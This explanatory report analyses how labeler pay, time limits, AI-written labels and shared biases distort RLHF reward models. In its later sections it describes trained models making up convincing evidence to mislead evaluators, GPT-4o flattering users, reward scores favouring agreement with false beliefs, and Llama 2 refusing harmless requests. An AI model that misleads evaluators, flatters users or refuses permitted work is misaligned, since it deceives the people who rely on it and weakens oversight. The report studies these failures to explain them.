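Gold questions and agreement scores are still worth using, mainly because they catch careless work at low cost. On a yes-or-no task, someone clicking at random has about a 0.3 per cent chance of scoring 70 per cent or more on 50 gold questions, and their kappa with an attentive colleague will be close to zero. The attack that Checco and colleagues describe saves much time only if many workers cooperate, and most people paid a few cents a task may never organise that. For drawing boxes around cars, where people tend to make different mistakes, a pass mark and a majority vote are probably enough.

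Teams also often have no better measure available at the same price. Harvey and colleagues note that a team that knew the right answer to every item would not need labelers. At most, it can pay an expert to redo a sample of the ordinary work. Teams can also base pay on these random checks, and some payment schemes reward honest answers even when no one can check them.

Using both scores helps because they detect different labelers. Gold questions expose two labelers who agree perfectly because they share a bad shortcut. Agreement covers all the ordinary tasks that two people label, so it can expose labelers who answer the gold questions carefully and guess on everything else. Labelers who recognise the gold questions and share a shortcut for the remaining tasks will pass both checks. Checco and colleagues mention such a shortcut, for example always choosing the first option, as a way around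 checks for random answers.

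## Time limits, pay rules and labels written by AI

Labelers can pass gold questions and agree with one another even when none of them has enough time to do the work properly. How long they spend on a task depends largely on how the company pays them and what would make it stop giving them work.

### What each rule rewards

*How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) explains that Outlier, a platform owned by the labeling company Scale AI, treats its labelers as independent contractors and pays them per task. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes two time limits that affect pay. A labeler at Telus, which supplies labelers to Google, said that pay stops once a task has taken as long as the company estimated. A former Outlier labeler described tasks that expired after one hour and paid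 nothing if the work ran over.

The table shows hourly earnings under each rule for a task that should take five minutes. A worker who finishes in five minutes earns $1.25, or $15 an hour, which was the median wage in the study.

| Time taken | Hourly pay | Hourly pay up to the estimate | Piece pay | Piece pay with a five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | $15 | $15 | $25 | $25 |
| 5 minutes | $15 | $15 | $15 | $15 |
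| 10 minutes | $15 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $0 |

Under plain hourly pay, a labeler loses no money by reading carefully. If pay stops at the five-minute estimate, she isn't paid for any time after that, but she has no reason to finish in three minutes. Under piece pay, every minute of reading lowers her hourly earnings. The strict limit does the most damage just before it expires, because a labeler who is still unsure after four and a half minutes can guess and earn $1.25, or keep checking and probably earn nothing.

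Two thirds of the labelers in the study also spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent received pay for time without tasks. For a labeler who earns $15 an hour for the median 29 paid hours, three unpaid hours lower the effective rate to about $13.60 an hour, which is another reason to hurry when tasks arrive.

Approval rates encourage labelers to give the answer they think the checker expects. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a customer can reject an answer and pay nothing for it. Customers can also restrict their tasks to people with, for example, at least 95 per cent of their past work approved. At that threshold, a labeler needs 19 approvals to make up for one rejection. A former Outlier labeler with expertise in business described being marked down by a checker who had no such expertise. The labeler said managers often avoided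 the work of a proper appeal and advised people to raise their average by doing more tasks.

Platforms use these records to decide who gets work. Data workers told researchers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre, that they had little right to appeal and often did not know whether a person or an AI system had assessed them. In the American study, 31 per cent of labelers had been suspended, most of them without pay, and only 14 per cent thought the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. People who don't know what will get them removed have reason to avoid standing out. One labeler wondered whether she was ahead of the others or in the middle, much like the Microsoft engineer who used AI just enough to look normal.

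AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to take part, and AWU-CWA, as a union, has an interest in finding bad conditions. The study also contains careless errors, such as calling 31 per cent "nearly a quarter". Its percentages are weak evidence about labelers in general, but its descriptions of the pay rules are more useful, since a rule can change how people work wherever it exists.

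### Timers on Google's rating work

In September 2025 the Guardian reported on labelers who rated answers from Google's AI model, Gemini, through the contractor GlobalLogic. One labeler's time limit for each task had dropped from 30 minutes to 15, which had to cover reading, checking and rating answers of about 500 words.

When a labeler's time limit is cut from 30 minutes to 15, she still needs about two minutes to read 500 words, so she has about 13 minutes for checking instead of 28. If looking up one claim takes two minutes, she can check six claims instead of 14. In an answer with ten factual claims, four would go unchecked, and her label would look the same as one from a labeler who had checked everything.

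Other labelers on Google's projects described similar pressure. One, who worked for a GlobalLogic subcontractor, fact-checked all day with five minutes for each task. Another recalled the head of the rating projects telling staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had yet to win the contract. If contractors compete on speed, the time limit may depend more on what wins the contract than on what the task requires. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes an earlier Bloomberg report on contractors who reviewed answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, at great speed for as little as $14 an hour.

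The usual quality checks can easily miss errors caused by time limits. The Telus labeler described a three-hour YouTube video that she had five minutes to check for rule violations. Five minutes is less than 3 per cent of the video. If three people each watch only the opening and see nothing wrong, they agree perfectly, and the majority vote marks the video as fine. A gold question with a violation in the second hour would expose the problem, but nearly everybody would fail it, and the company would probably withdraw it as unfair, leaving only questions that people can answer in the time allowed.

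Google said in December 2024 that these ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, but that in aggregate they help it measure how well its systems are working (Engadget, *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, 2024). If so, no single hurried rating changes Gemini. Google also has many ratings to combine, since an organiser quoted in The Nation (2025) estimated that it may rely on as many as 12,000 contracted AI workers.

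A short timer pushes all raters towards whatever they can judge quickly, and combining their ratings does not remove an error they share. Ratings can also affect a product without being used to train it. Kirn Gill, who rates search results for Google through Telus, compares the results of two versions of the search algorithm side by side. If Google uses such comparisons to choose between versions, which version people get depends partly on what raters had time to notice.

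### When labelers may no longer skip

GlobalLogic's instructions used to tell labelers to skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to rate it, for example in coding or mathematics, Android Authority reports. In late 2024 Google began encouraging labelers to rate the parts of the answers they understood instead, TechCrunch revealed that December.

Google replied that the change would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because labelers were rating only what they understood and could still give useful feedback on things like formatting. That is reasonable if the company records formatting and factual ratings separately. If it combines them into one overall score, nobody can later tell whether a high score for an answer about chemistry reflects its chemistry or its formatting.

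Suppose a labeler receives 100 pairs of specialist answers and must mark the better answer in each pair. She knows enough to judge 60 of the pairs and gets 85 per cent of those right. She can only guess on the other 40.

| | She may skip | She must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Labels she produces | 60 | 100 |
| Correct labels | 51 | 71 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 71% |
| Pairs left for somebody else | 40 | 0 |

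If an annotator who can judge only 60 of 100 pairs labels all of them, her output rises by two thirds, and the company no longer has to find an expert for the other 40. If she and her colleagues all prefer the neater answer when they are out of their depth, they will agree on those 40 pairs as well.

A labeler on piece pay can skip slow tasks and keep the quick ones, so a company has a legitimate reason to limit skipping. If nobody picks up the skipped tasks, the dataset will contain mostly easy ones. But a company can also count skips by type of task to find the time estimates that need changing. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, more than 60 per cent of labelers skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the estimate was too short, and a third did so frequently every week.

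### Paying for spam at Scale AI

Piece pay with weak checks also attracts people who do not intend to do the work. In the example above, someone who submitted nonsense every 30 seconds would earn $150 an hour until the company noticed.

Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises a 2025 Inc. magazine investigation into Bulba Experts, a programme in which Scale AI's contractors helped to train Google's AI systems. The programme called for experts in various fields, but internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024 described a flood of spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by GPT models.

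Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers were still paid because Scale had too few people to catch them. Some of those it caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location. A former manager said that nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees clients required, and that the company once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers".

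Both accounts could be partly right, because the memos about spam show that somebody at the company had been looking for it. The documents are good evidence of what managers knew and what they told staff to do. Managers advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect AI-written text, and called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Kenya and Venezuela. The second measure uses location as a crude proxy for honesty, so it would exclude honest experts in Kenya and could miss spammers who hide their location with a VPN.

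Leaked documents cannot show how common spam was, because managers write about problems more often than about ordinary days, and leakers choose which documents to pass on. The documents also don't show how much spam reached Google. The claims about payment and missing checks come from former workers' memories. A company's own records of cheating may also be wrong. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes other exposed Scale files, first reported by Business Insider, that marked some contractors as cheating and noted that the company had banned others by mistake.

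Some labelers give bad answers for reasons other than money. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed a labeler who had worked for various AI companies and either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The labeler doubted that this mattered much, because hundreds of other people rate answers too. The lead that better answers have over worse ones shrinks by 10 per cent if a tenth of all choices are random, and by 20 per cent if a tenth are deliberately reversed.

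### Why labels from a language model pass the checks

A labeler who wants to save time can now paste the task into a chatbot instead of writing gibberish, and the chatbot's answer will usually be relevant and well written. Companies often ask labelers to explain their choices in writing, partly to make sure they have thought about them. But a language model can write a fluent explanation for any choice, including a wrong one, so a well-written explanation is now much weaker evidence of thought.

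Agreement between labelers is also weaker evidence that a label is correct when they use a language model. Suppose the tax assistant's labelers choose between two answers, one of which is better. Careful labelers choose correctly 75 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. A language model chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time, and we assume for simplicity that it makes the same choice whoever asks.

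| | Five careful labelers | Five labelers using the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each labeler | 75% | 80% |
| Chance of scoring 70% on 50 gold questions | 84% | 97% |
| Agreement between any two | 62.5% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.25 | 1 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 90% | 80% |

The company's scores for individual labelers all improve, while the finished labels get worse. All five labelers use the model, so their five labels amount to one opinion. If only three used it, they would still decide every vote and make their careful colleagues look inaccurate, as the labelers with the bullet-point shortcut did.

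The result depends on how accurate the model is. If it were right 95 per cent of the time, its labels would be better than those of five careful people, and the company might welcome them for questions with a factual answer. It could also get them more cheaply by querying the model directly.

If the company wants to know what people prefer, a label copied from a model is a problem no matter how accurate it is, because it records the model's preference under a person's name. Harvey and colleagues call this problem identity. Gold questions won't reveal it, since they test whether an answer is right and not who chose it.

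Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, asked researchers when labelers should be allowed to use AI. Of the 120 who answered, about half accepted it in some situations, most often to polish grammar. Another third accepted it in studies of how people use AI, and 12 per cent said it was never acceptable.

### How many labelers use AI

Nobody knows how many labelers use AI to write their answers. The best-known early estimate comes from a 2023 study of crowdworkers by Veselovsky and co-authors, which Velutharambath and colleagues cite as showing that 30 to 40 per cent relied on language models to produce text. They also cite a 2025 study in which 34 per cent of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, said they used language models for open-ended questions. The two figures measure different things. The first is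 an outside estimate for one period, when these tools were new, while the second relies on people admitting to something that could cost them their pay.

Outside estimates are also sensitive to the method of detection. Suppose a detector flags a share R of all answers. If it catches a share d of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones, the true share t of AI-written answers is

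t = (R − f)/(d − f)

When a detector flags 30 per cent of answers as AI-written, the true share depends on the detector's error rates. If it catches 90 per cent of AI-written answers and wrongly flags 20 per cent of human ones, the true share is about 14 per cent. If it catches 60 per cent and wrongly flags 5 per cent, the true share is about 45 per cent. Researchers rarely know these two rates for their own labelers, because detectors work much worse on reworded text and unfamiliar kinds of writing.

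Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. This 44 per cent is weak evidence of how many labelers use AI, because a researcher had to notice the problem only once to be counted. The figure could be too high, since researchers worried about AI were more likely to respond, or too low, since well-disguised answers go unnoticed. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported the problem more often (60 per cent), perhaps because they had run more studies. Nine of the 155 admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which had not asked them to avoid it.

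Most of this evidence concerns written answers. Much of the data for reward models consists of choices between two answers, and a choice contains no text to check for signs of AI writing. AI use is therefore probably hardest to measure in the labels that RLHF depends on most.

### Catching labelers who use AI

A later study by Veselovsky and co-authors, published in 2025, covered how to prevent AI use as well as how common it is. Velutharambath and colleagues cite it as finding that measures such as telling people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste can reduce AI use but do not eliminate it. Among the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers, 31 had taken precautions, and about two thirds of those had included a warning. The survey's questions about precautions went only to researchers who had found AI-written answers, so these figures do not show that the precautions were useless.

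Seventeen of the 44 rejected the suspicious answers, and the same number blocked the labelers. The share of honest people among those punished depends on how common AI use is. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of AI-written answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. If 30 per cent of labelers use AI, about one in nine of the people it flags is honest. If 5 per cent use AI, about half are honest.

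Scale's supervisors were told to use an AI detector in 2023 or 2024, but a document that Cox obtained from a more recent OpenAI project forbids detectors as unreliable. It tells contractors who review labelers' work to judge the overall pattern and never to explain why they suspect somebody, because an explanation would help labelers hide their AI use. This secrecy may also leave an innocent labeler unable to defend herself.

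The main penalty for using AI is removal. Mercor, which supplies contractors for OpenAI projects, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete the work and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. One contractor said people lose their work over this all the time, but that is one worker's impression of a group of thousands, and it doesn't establish a rate. Another, who had lost a job this way, admitted using AI for "a little boost" and said they felt no joy in the work.

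These contractors look for very fast work as one sign of AI use, and 28 of the 44 researchers mentioned it too. But short time estimates and piece pay also encourage fast work, so a labeler hurrying to beat the timer can look like someone using AI. Someone who does use AI can wait a few minutes before submitting the answer, and the company pays for that time if the work is paid hourly.

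## What a model learns from distorted labels

A label from someone who hurried, or who pasted the task into a chatbot, looks like any other label, and the company trains its reward model on all of them together. The harm a wrong label does depends mostly on whether other labelers make the same mistake.

### How a reward model turns choices into scores

A labeler who compares two answers records only which one is better, but the reward model has to give each answer a number. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe as widely used. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a labeler prefers A is

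P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, so a reward of 3 means little without the scores of other answers.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 60 per cent of labelers prefer A to B, the best fit puts A's score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above B's. If the company records only the majority choice, the data show a unanimous preference for A, and the fit keeps improving as the gap widens. Other comparisons limit the gap, but the reward model still overestimates how strongly labelers prefer A.

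The reward model will also score many answers that no labeler has seen, using features that tend to go with winning, such as a worked calculation or a reference to the tax code. An error in the labels therefore affects scores well beyond the pairs where it occurred. If answers with bullet points win more often than they should, the model gives bullet points extra credit on every question.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

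An independent error is a mistake that one labeler makes for her own reasons, such as misreading a figure or guessing when tired. If labelers guess on a random fifth of their tasks, an answer that 75 per cent of attentive people would prefer wins 70 per cent of the time, and its estimated lead shrinks from 1.10 to 0.85. The better answer still ranks higher, and the estimate becomes steadier as the company collects more labels. Guessing does more damage when it is concentrated in one subject. If labelers guess mainly on chemistry, the leads shrink most there, and training rewards the language model less for correct chemistry answers.

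Adding more labelers doesn't reduce an error they all share. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5 on the reward scale, but B is longer, and hurried labelers overrate it by 1 because of its length. A careful labeler prefers A 62 per cent of the time, and a hurried one only 38 per cent. The table gives the chance that a majority of labelers picks the better answer.

| Labels on the pair | Careful labelers | Hurried labelers |
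|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72% | 28% |
| 25 | 90% | 10% |
| 101 | 99% | under 1% |

The hurried group sometimes gets the right answer by luck with five labels, but almost never with 101. A company that reacts to poor results by buying more labels from the same people on the same terms will only get the same mistake more consistently.

Hurried labelers judge answers by what they can assess quickly, such as length, confident tone or neat layout. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or verbose, or that agreed with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues more generally that working conditions shared by all labelers may bias them in the same way.

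Labelers can share errors even without time pressure. One is a preference for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes work by Sharma and colleagues, who examined existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. A company's instructions can also push all its labelers the same way. In 2023 Meta's Llama 2 chat models became known for refusing harmless requests, and a common test was to ask how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, which means stopping a program. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert thinks it inaccurate to blame the training method. The company's data guidelines had set a balance between safety and usefulness, and the standing instructions given to the deployed models also played a part. Labelers who followed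 such guidelines correctly would all have favoured refusals.

### How much of a measured gain is real

Write the reward model's score for an answer as

R = V + S

where V is the answer's true quality and S is the extra credit that the reward model has learned from a shared error, such as credit for length. Suppose that both follow bell curves and have nothing to do with each other. Let the standard deviation of V be 1, and call that of S σS. An answer with a high score usually has some of each, and on average the real gain is

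real gain = measured gain × σV² / (σV² + σS²)

The researchers behind *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* prove the same formula for a reward model whose scores contain random noise.

Now suppose the company draws 16 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of R is √(1 + σS²).

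| Spread of the shared error (σS) | Measured gain | Share that is real | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 100% | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 80% | 1.58 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 20% | 0.79 |

The measured gain grows as the labels get worse, because selection can raise R further when S is larger. A manager who compared two labeling contractors by how much the reward rose afterwards would pick the one whose labelers had the stronger shared bias. The manager could not tell from R alone how much of the score came from V and how much from S.

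In this example the shared error wastes effort but never makes the answers worse than they were, since every real gain is positive. That changes if S and V pull against each other, as they do when padding crowds out useful explanation. Let ρ be the correlation between them. Each unit of measured gain then contains

(σV² + ρσVσS) / (σV² + σS² + 2ρσVσS)

units of real gain. With σS = 2 and ρ = −0.6, the best of 16 answers shows a measured gain of 2.85 and a real loss of 0.22. As with the bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, the harm depends on how much the rewarded thing displaces the valuable thing.

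A small bias in the labels can also cause a large bias in the model's behaviour. Suppose users sometimes state a false belief about tax, and hurried labelers choose the answer that agrees with it 55 per cent of the time. This gives the agreeing answer a score only 0.2 higher. Suppose too that a fifth of the language model's answers agree with the false belief, and that the answers are otherwise equally good. In a sample of 16 answers, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one agrees with the user, and an agreeing answer will then have the highest score. An assistant that returns the highest-scoring answer will therefore agree with the false belief 97 per cent of the time.

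*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process formally. It first examines what happens as optimisation against a fixed reward increases, then traces the effect back to the preference data. It identifies a kind of labeler bias and proves that this bias predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness. This connects a finished model's behaviour to something a company could look for in its labels before training.

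### When more optimisation makes the answers worse

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, who experimented on models of the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) instead. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always chose the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

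The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. The researchers described the curves in terms of a distance d, the square root of a quantity called KL divergence, which measures how far a model's answers have moved from those it gave before. For keeping the best of n answers, the gold score was

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it was

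R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α is roughly how quickly the answers improve at first, and β is how strongly the improvement wears off. The curve for best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, so a company that optimises to twice the peak distance ends up with answers no better than it started with, even though its measured reward is much higher. Reinforcement learning has to move the model further than best-of-n to reach its peak, and it also over-optimises more slowly.

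The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question. They then tested its predictions on up to 60,000, which gives stronger evidence than fitting a curve afterwards. The formula for reinforcement learning is less exact, because it gives an infinitely steep rise at the start.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to better answers. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Larger language models started out better, but they gained less and over-optimised by about the same amount. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping the training early. Lambert, however, lists larger language models among the remedies and expects the penalty to reduce over-optimisation. The researchers warned that their result on the penalty could depend on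 their training settings, so the disagreement may not be deep.

Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall, because under the formula for R = V + S, true quality always rises with the score. The researchers attribute the fall mostly to extremal failure. A small reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true of its training data, and the language model then produces answers longer than any in that data.

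Fresh labels help with this because labelers who compare the new, very long answers can teach the reward model that they have become too long. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd ln k to the final gold score. Four rounds would add twice as much as two. The assumptions must fail eventually, since under the formula the gold score would grow without limit as rounds were added.

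The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so over-optimisation happened without any labeling errors. The researchers call the absence of such errors their main limitation, and mention people choosing answers that only appear to match what they want. More rounds of labeling do little to fix that problem if the labelers still reward length.

A common test for over-optimisation can also miss biases that labelers share. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and co-authors split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimised a language model against one reward model and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first stopped carrying over to the second. This test is good at catching quirks of one reward model, such as a rare word that happens to raise its scores. But if both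 halves come from labelers who favour long answers, both reward models will score long answers higher, and the two scores will rise together as the answers get longer.

### Wrong answers that persuade people

People reading the final answers might notice errors that the reward model missed. Wen and colleagues tested whether training can make mistakes harder for people to see. In one task, a language model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers knew the right answers and used 250 questions to compare each model before and after reinforcement learning.

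Thirty-five paid evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading task, with three minutes for each question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and earned more for correct judgements ($3 rather than $1.50 on the reading task).

The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on earlier human judgements of the same kind of question and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. People approved more of the language model's answers after training in all three settings, but the answers were hardly more often correct.

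| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The increases of 24.1 and 18.3 per cent in the paper's summary are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators approved wrong answers about 60 per cent more often in both cases. On the reading task with the task-specific reward, their judgements ended up wrong more than half the time.

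The evaluators worked at least as hard after the model was trained. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, while the original model's sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other. The trained model also made up more convincing evidence, including statistics.

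The programming task had too few human judgements to train a reward model. The researchers had noticed that evaluators usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. The evaluators worked in a hurry, and their judgements had a correlation of 0.59 with this crude rule, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another, but only 0.49 with true correctness. After training, wrong programs often passed every test that an evaluator wrote, and were harder to read.

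Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs may account for much of this result. They examined the code and found that the training software cut each passage in the reading task after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, so in most cases the language model could not have determined the right answer from its input. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. They then repeated one of the reading experiments, giving both models the full passages, using a newer language model and making some other changes. This time accuracy rose along with the reward.

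The re-run did not settle the matter completely. It covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the work with human evaluators. Restoring the cuts while keeping the newer model made accuracy much lower, but accuracy did not decline over the course of training, so the cuts alone do not explain the original pattern. In the programming task, the software cut about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions, which was a milder fault. Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common in popular training software. They had also withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time cannot check a long article either.

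That defence is partly right. The experiment is poor evidence about RLHF in general, since a company would normally let its models read the text they are asked about. It is more useful for showing what happens when nobody has time to open the source, because a labeler with five minutes for a three-hour video is in much the same position as that reward model. The corrected experiment supports this reading, as the reward became a better guide once the reward model had the information it needed to check the answer. Neither side disputes that people approved more wrong answers from the trained models, or that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

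### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, went along with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting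 sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless one at a time can combine like this because training favours whichever kind of answer scores higher overall. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.6 above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.9 higher. If the ratings have a weight w and the main signal the rest, the candid answer leads by

0.6(1 − w) − 0.9w = 0.6 − 1.5w

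The style without flattery earns a higher reward as long as the weight on ratings is below 40 per cent. Three changes that each raise the weight by 15 points would pass if OpenAI tested them separately, but together they would make flattery the style with the higher reward. These weights are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its own.

Before release, offline tests generally looked fine, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal that had helped to train the model, so the trial was likely to repeat the signal's error. None of the company's pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. Some experienced staff who test new models by hand did say that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery.

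OpenAI released the model because its metrics looked good, despite testers' concerns. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It later called the release "the wrong call" and said it would block future releases over similar concerns, even when trials with users looked good.

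The users had no reason to game the metric, since OpenAI wasn't scoring them and nobody was paid or removed because of a click. Most of them probably clicked honestly, on answers that had pleased them. The proxy failed because an answer can please a user at first and still be bad advice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the week of the rollback, says that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better proxy, but it takes longer to measure, and a flattered user may stay satisfied for a long time.

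This account comes from OpenAI, which made the mistake and described its explanation as an early assessment. Its posts give no figures for how sycophantic the model became. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The sequence of events is more credible, because OpenAI had little to gain from inventing testers whose doubts it had overruled.

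### Labelers who misreport on purpose

The labelers described so far don't care what the finished model does. Others might, for instance because they want a chatbot to share their strong political views. Such a labeler can gain by misreporting her preferences.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give a simple example, adapted here to answers about tax. One labeler values only plain wording and another values only legal detail. Answer A has half a unit of each. Answer B has three quarters of a unit of plain wording and no legal detail. If both labelers report honestly, a system that adds up their preferences picks A, which is worth 1 in total against 0.75 for B, and the first labeler gets 0.5. If she instead pretends to dislike legal detail as much as the second labeler likes it, their reports about detail cancel out and the system picks B for its plain wording. She then gets 0.75 and the second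 labeler gets nothing.

Labelers who only choose between two answers can still overstate a preference, because under the Bradley–Terry model more consistent choices imply a stronger preference. Suppose nine labelers slightly prefer tax answers that include a warning about penalties, choosing them 60 per cent of the time, and a tenth slightly prefers answers without one. If he chooses honestly, he picks answers without the warning 60 per cent of the time, but he can overstate his preference by picking them 99 per cent of the time.

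| How the company combines the ten | Tenth labeler honest | Tenth labeler exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each person's estimated lead | +0.32 | −0.09 |
| Median of each person's estimated lead | +0.41 | +0.41 |
| Share of all choices that favour the warning | 58% | 54% |

A positive lead favours the warning. If the company estimates each person's preferences separately and averages them, one labeler overrules the other nine. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for one such method, a single strategic labeler can in the worst case make the trained model deliver close to no value when nearly the highest possible value was available. Their proof uses a labeler who disagrees strongly with everybody else and overstates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The proof does not estimate how often this happens.

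A method is strategyproof if no labeler can ever get a result she likes better by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k labelers, any strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total benefit, however many labels it has. The reason comes from voting theory, where a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or only ever choose between two fixed options. Following one voter serves the others badly when they want the opposite, and the two fixed options may both be bad.

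They therefore settle for approximate protection. Their method takes the median of the labelers' estimated preferences on each feature and allows for uncertainty by judging a model on the least favourable estimate that fits the data. In the table, the tenth labeler is already on the far side of the median, so moving further away does not change the median. The method assumes, among other things, that a model could offer any mix of the features, which is impossible with length and brevity because more of one means less of the other.

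The guarantee also depends on how much each person labels. A labeler's possible gain from misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels she provides. Adding labelers brings the median closer to the average preference, but part of the possible loss grows in proportion to k/√n, where k is the number of labelers. Doubling the number of labelers therefore takes four times as many labels from each of them to keep that part constant. The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If seven labelers mildly like a kind of joke (+0.4) and three hate it (−2), the average is −0.32 but the median is +0.4, so a system that follows the median keeps the jokes.

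The table's last row suggests the simpler approach of counting choices without estimating how strongly each person feels. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (August 2026) prove that a rule is strategyproof if it uses only which side each person takes on each question, provided that an extra vote for a side never counts against it. A labeler who can misstate only the direction of her preference gains nothing by doing so, because voting for the side she likes less can't help her.

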